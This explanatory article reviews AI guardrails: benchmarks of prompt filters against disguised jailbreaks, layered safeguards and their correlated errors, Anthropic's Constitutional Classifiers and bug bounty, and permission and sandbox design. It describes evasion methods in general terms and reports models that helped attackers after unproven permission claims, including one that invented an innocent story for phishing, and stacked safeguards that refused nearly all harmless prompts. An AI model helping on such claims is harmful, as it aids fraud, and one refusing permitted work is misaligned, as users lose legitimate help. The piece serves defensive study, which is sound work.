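| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.915 | 0.6927 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.05, 0.14, 0.05 | 68 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | 0.8106 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 579 ms |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.888 | 0.9300 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82, 0.46, 0.23 | 1,463 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.901 | 0.8500 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 | 47 ms |
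| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.911 | 0.9500 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.85, 0.95, 0.96 | 3,486 ms |

All 14 filters had an AUROC between 0.831 and 0.925 on the benchmark, but AUROC predicted the other results poorly. PIGuard had the highest AUROC but gave low average scores to two of the three kinds of disguised prompt. The second version of Prompt Guard beat the first on the benchmark but did far worse on every kind of disguise.

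A guard can give a disguised prompt a high score without working out the hidden request. The first Prompt Guard has only 86 million parameters and gave plain harmful requests an average score of 0.41, so it was probably reacting to how odd the disguised text looked. Its threshold of 0.9999 suggests it also gives very high scores to many harmless prompts. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a filter can't simply block such text, because programmers, students and puzzle fans send similar text for good reasons. But they didn't test harmless text in the same disguises, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

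These prompts also differ from the ones in the theorem, which look ordinary to every fast filter. Each of the three practical disguises got an average score of at least 0.99 from one of the small classifiers.

The clearest evidence for resource asymmetry comes from the two DeepSeek models, which both have 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of V3 trained to reason in writing before it answers. V3, which answers immediately, gave disguised prompts an average score of 0.05 or less, while R1 gave them at least 0.85 but took about 74 times as long. YuFeng-XGuard reasoned less than R1, and its scores on disguised prompts didn't improve even though it took more than eight times as long with reasoning as without.

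Fairoze and colleagues put the extra delay needed for detection at 3 to 70 times. The ratio depends heavily on which models are compared, since R1 took about 700 times as long as Protect AI's classifier. Timings also vary between laboratories. The 277 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2 is six times what Lan and colleagues measured. R1's average of 3.5 seconds understates the delay for disguised prompts, where it matters most, because they required tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, compared with an overall average of about 2,400.

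### What extra time buys on ordinary prompts

Most prompts contain no hidden meaning, and on these a slower guard may be no better. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model twice on the same examples, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 scores, on a scale of 100, were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na regenerated a reasoning guard's reasoning, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs, so the verdict was usually fixed before the guard began to reason.

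Reasoning can make a guard less useful at a strict threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning raised overall accuracy. But when the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless texts, their safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. One harmless text went from a 9% to a 99% probability of being unsafe as the model wrote out its reasoning. Because so many mistakes scored near 1, raising the threshold enough to remove the false alarms also removed most of the correct detections. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning kept much of the benefit of each.

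These results are consistent with the DeepSeek comparison. Na suggests that standard benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores, and expects reasoning to help when a decision requires several dependent steps. Working out what a disguised request means requires such steps.

Reasoning makes a guard much slower. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured about 10 seconds per verdict for a reasoning guard that reads text and images, and 68 milliseconds for one that gives only a label. To keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a guard to replace its written reasoning with six internal steps. It matched the average F1 of a guard that writes its reasoning out, and ran 12.9 times as fast. *RealGuard* (2026) reports better results on harmful requests with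 the same approach, at 57 milliseconds per verdict. Both papers used standard benchmarks. Six internal steps are unlikely to be enough for a disguise that takes hundreds of steps to undo.

### The case for checking outputs

Fairoze and colleagues want developers to put more effort into preventing harmful outputs and less into detecting harmful inputs. They reason that most attackers need an answer they can read. By the time the protected model has written one, it has decoded the prompt, which the input filter lacked the compute to do. An output filter can then judge the plain text with fairly little compute. The researchers still recommend input filters for rejecting obvious attacks early.

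The argument is sound for harm that is visible in the text, but there is little direct evidence for it. The services that resisted often began a harmful answer and then withdrew it, which suggests an output filter, though outsiders can't confirm this. The evaluation of 14 guards covered only prompts, and only 14 harmful answers reached the output filters in Unit 42's comparison.

An output filter adds delay. It also has to read everything the service displays, including visible reasoning, where Fairoze and colleagues found harmful material even when the final answer was a refusal. If the model is running as an agent, the filter has to act before the agent sends an email or deletes a file.

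Staged filters send only suspicious prompts to a slower check. This doesn't remove the gap between the filter and the model it protects, because the fast first stage still has to flag a disguised prompt before the slower check runs.

Another option is a detector that reads the protected model's internal states while the model runs. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that these states contain the most informative evidence, which external guards miss. Such a detector can use the unpacking the model has already done instead of repeating it. The theorem on prompt filters doesn't apply to it, because the theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals. This doesn't establish that the detector would be reliable, and an operator that rents a model from another company usually can't install one.

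## What several layers add

Operators often add a second filter to make up for the weaknesses of the first. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if the second filter misses 80% of the attacks that the first one missed, adding it only reduces the share that gets through from 10% to 8%.

### Filters that miss the same attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

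P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two filters that each miss 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0 gives the hoped-for 1%, a correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, and the 8% in the example corresponds to a correlation of 0.78.

Filters trained on similar data may share errors because they learn the same shortcuts. If two companies built advertisement filters from the same spam archive and gardening newsletter, both filters would learn that "qz7" is a sign of harmless text, and an advertisement containing the code might pass both.

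Filters that have nothing in common can also fail together, because some attacks are hard for any filter to recognise. Suppose one attack in ten is hard, and each filter misses 90% of the hard attacks and 1% of the rest. Each filter then misses about 10% of all attacks. If the filters miss hard attacks independently of each other, 81% of the hard attacks get past both, which is about 8% of all attacks.

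Yang (2026) measured the overlap in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as shell commands. A safe system would block 560 of them. Yang tested four LLM judges and 174 fixed rules, each of which matches a pattern in the action's text.

| Pair | Missed by each | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
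| The rules and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both judges in the first row are Claude models, but using judges from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek judge's errors overlapped with those of the Claude and OpenAI judges about as much as the Claude judges' errors overlapped with each other. Yang could not determine why the errors overlapped. Hard cases explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on how he measured difficulty.

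The result for the rules is encouraging but may not generalize. The team that built the rules also supplied the test actions, and had added rules whenever one large part of the test exposed a gap. The rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services and other areas they didn't target. On shell code collected by another team, the errors of rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Yang also didn't test an attacker who could study the rules and write an action that matches none of them.

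A layer's error rate on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other layers. When Yang added a pack of cloud rules to the rule layer, that layer alone missed a fifth fewer harmful actions. But alongside any three of the judges, the new rules caught nothing extra, because the judges already caught the same actions.

### How false alarms accumulate

If any layer can block a text on its own, every layer adds false alarms. Seven independent layers with a false positive rate of 1% each would block 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, of harmless texts. The rate is lower if the layers flag the same harmless texts. An extra layer that overlaps with the others therefore stops fewer additional attacks but also annoys users less, while one that works quite differently tends to add more false alarms.

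Alotaibi and Ahmed found that real layers can do worse than this calculation suggests. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model they chose because attacks on it often succeed. The safeguards were an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes that read the model's internal state, two filters for odd-looking text, an added instruction that encourages refusals, and a voting layer that runs several altered copies of each prompt and returns an answer from the majority.

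Vicuna alone left 8 of 100 harmless prompts unanswered. Adding one safeguard left 8 to 39 unanswered, depending on the safeguard, and adding all seven left 83. Only 60 of the prompts had gone unanswered in at least one of the single-safeguard runs. The other 23 failed only when the safeguards ran together, because some safeguards change the prompt or answer that others then process. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, built to test for excessive refusals, Vicuna with all seven safeguards left 398 unanswered.

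Combining safeguards also gave less protection than separate tests of each one implied. The next table gives the share of harmful requests that an adaptive attacker got Vicuna to answer. Without safeguards, the share was 74%. The "predicted" column counts the requests that succeeded against every safeguard in the combination when the attacker faced each one separately.

| Combination | Best single safeguard | Predicted | Measured |
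|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters for odd text | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Probe and added instruction | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Odd-text filter and voting | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All except the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs of layers protected better than the stronger layer alone. Nearly all of the full stack's protection came from the guard model, and how well it worked depended on the attack. A different automated attacker succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, despite having a thirtieth of the budget.

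Vicuna and its safeguards differ greatly from a modern commercial system, so the exact rates won't carry over. Operators should probably still test the whole system with both attacks and harmless traffic, because neither error rate can be worked out from tests of the parts. They also need to repeat the test when a part changes, which can happen without notice. In Yang's study, a hosted service answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one he requested, and for 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log.

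### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a layered system with published results from both ordinary traffic and determined attackers. They protect Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples, guided by a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. The original version, from 2025, had an input filter and an output filter. It required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor.

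Their first change was to judge the question and the answer together. An output filter that sees only "25 minutes at 180 degrees" can't identify what is being heated. The new "exchange classifier" reads the prompt, then reassesses the conversation every few tokens as the answer is generated, and can stop the answer partway through. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of filters because a larger model now processed the answers.

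To reduce the cost, the researchers added a cheaper classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. The cheaper classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the stronger one, so together they cost roughly 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of what it would cost to run the stronger one on all traffic. With newer models and faster software as well, the total fell to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's cost. As with other staged filters, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

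The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the protected model's internal state. An LLM judge's last step is a similar calculation. The protected model produces its internal state anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that a probe takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

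Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If training penalised low scores on the opening, the probe would learn to distrust harmless openings. The researchers therefore averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the error at each position t by its averaged logit z:

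wₜ = exp(zₜ) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged logits of −3, −3 and 2. The last position gets about 99% of the weight, so the two low scores before it add little to the probe's penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the highest score, which heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The system then combines the two logits:

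z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 1 and the classifier gives −2, the combined logit is −0.35, or a score of 0.41. The classifier can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe logit, but a very strong probe logit can also outweigh the classifier.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, combining the probe with the small classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. The probe's and small classifier's scores were also less correlated than the two text classifiers' scores, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Like Yang's results for rules and judges, this suggests that layers complement each other better when they use different evidence. But reading internal states doesn't by itself make a probe robust. The better of Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but none from an attacker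 who could check each attempt against it.

Anthropic paid outsiders up to $35,000 to find a single method that would get all eight forbidden questions answered. The researchers counted a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of the questions answered, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
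|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the newest system were only as robust as the oldest, a result at least this good would occur about one time in seven. The campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and protected models. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, nobody found a method that got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail. The system with two text classifiers had passed the same test, but experts working outside the bounty programme later found, with substantial effort, methods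 that worked generally.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, some of them presumably correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the original system's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came from something other than the new design. The narrow subject also helps keep the rate low, because few people ask about anything close to nerve agents. A filter for violence or hacking would have to judge many more borderline requests.

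### Watching accounts as well as messages

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its February 2026 post, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that AISI used an automated attack to evade leading production classifiers. The post discusses Constitutional Classifiers but does not mention their successor.

AISI's attempts to evade the classifiers involved hundreds of thousands of queries and triggered many flags. A classifier that judges each message separately doesn't use that history. AISI therefore recommends also monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, and doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. Its tests on OpenAI's system used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects that OpenAI would have closed an ordinary account after repeated flags.

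Banning accounts can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a guardrail catches 99% of attempts, each attempt is independent, and the operator closes an account after five flags. An attacker then has a 4.9% chance of getting anything through before the account closes, compared with 99.97% over 800 attempts without a ban. The attacker can open more accounts, so the operator also has to look for links between them, such as clusters of similar messages that keep setting off the filter. Requiring identity checks or payment would make new accounts harder to open.

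An ordinary user would rarely reach five flags by chance. If someone sends 300 harmless messages a month and each has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of five flags in a month is about one in 1.8 million. But real false alarms are less evenly spread. A toxicology teacher might set off the filter every week, so it makes sense for a person to review the account before the operator closes it.

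### What attackers were found to do

Most of the evidence on evasion comes from researchers, who look for interesting attacks. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published by Cisco Talos in August 2026, instead uses prompt logs that Talos recovered from the machines of people using AI for cybercrime or for hacking of doubtful legality. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, people claimed to have permission or to own the target system, and the model helped them.

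In one log, a man running a bulk-email operation asked whether it was legal to email people who had never signed up. The model called the plan close to phishing. He replied that the addresses came from his own former users, and the model withdrew its objection although he gave no proof. It also supplied an innocent explanation for the file names, which contradicted his story. In another log, a user was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and the model began to resist only after it had delivered a basic version.

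A professional security tester and a criminal can type the same claim word for word, so a better text classifier wouldn't solve this problem, and someone has to check the claim. In some of the logs, the model's replies included a request for written authorisation, but in others a short assertion was enough. An operator could make such checks consistent by requiring proof of identity and permission before its software makes a sensitive tool available.

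Some actors split a job across several sessions so that no single request looked alarming, which is another reason to monitor accounts over time. Others moved to models without safety training. A guardrail on a commercial service can't stop those people, though it may slow them down or leave them with a weaker model.

On this evidence, cleaning up unusual characters or retraining a judge on flip tokens would have stopped few of the people in the logs. A company with limited time should probably test plain false claims and polite persistence before elaborate disguises. But Talos doesn't report how many attempts succeeded, and its sample includes only people who carelessly left their logs where researchers could find them, so more skilled attackers may be underrepresented. Talos also seems to use "guardrails" mainly to mean the models' own refusals, so the logs provide little evidence about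 separate filters.

The people in the logs were also using AI tools themselves, not planting instructions for someone else's assistant to read, so a company whose assistant processes email from strangers still has to worry about prompt injection. For a rare but catastrophic harm such as a biological weapon, one capable attacker may matter more than many careless ones.

In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos tells companies not to trust model guardrails and to log what AI agents do on their networks. Talos belongs to Cisco, which itself sells guardrails and other security products.

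### Permissions, tools and human approval

A permission check compares each action with a list of what the agent may do, so it works however the request is worded and doesn't need to recognise an attack. Suppose an assistant that summarises recipes can read web pages but can't send email or open files. If a hidden instruction on a page causes the model to try to email the user's documents to a stranger, the attempt fails, and the worst result is a bad summary, because the software around the model never gave it access to email or files.

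This approach is central to guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), NCSC technical director David C compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can reliably prevent the older attack by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation because it reads everything as one sequence of tokens, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

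He advises developers to focus more on fixed safeguards that limit what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that opens a stranger's email would temporarily lose any tool that its owner wouldn't let the stranger use. This makes the assistant less convenient. For instance, it couldn't read a stranger's meeting request and check the owner's private calendar in the same step, so a developer might have to split the task or require the owner's approval.

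*AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, an article by the consulting firm Convective, cites similar advice from OWASP. OWASP's guidance on "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its task needs, recommends that systems check for authorisation themselves when they carry out an action, instead of relying on the model.

Yang describes two systems that don't rely on a classifier to assess the text. CaMeL checks the agent's permissions before each tool call, and Progent restricts which tools the agent may use and what inputs it may give them.

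Coding agents are harder to restrict because they have to run commands. Developers can put such an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. Willison (2026) describes a case in which a safety classifier let a coding agent start a malicious program, then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. He supports running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network connections, and keeping passwords and access keys out of their reach. A sandbox would probably have reduced the damage from both mistakes.

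Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they can't prevent a chatbot from writing dangerous advice, because it has permission to answer questions. Guarding against that kind of harm still requires training, filters and monitoring.

For actions that are sometimes legitimate, such as deleting a database, a system can ask a person to approve them. In Yang's tests, one judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. The judge's miss rate would be 1.4% if the reviewer stopped all 47 and 9.8% if the reviewer approved them all. Yang had no data on real reviewers, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

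Reviewers may also stop paying attention if most requests are harmless. The three Claude judges in Yang's main test wrongly flagged between 4 and 18 of 379 harmless actions. At those rates, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would interrupt a reviewer unnecessarily 11 to 47 times a day. Approval is likely to work better if the operator reserves it for a few actions that are hard to undo.

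In the NCSC guidance, David C accepts that detection and similar techniques can make attacks harder. But he warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword the text, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He recommends logging enough to notice an attack in progress, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Failed attempts to use a tool are especially informative, since an attacker will often need several tries. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.
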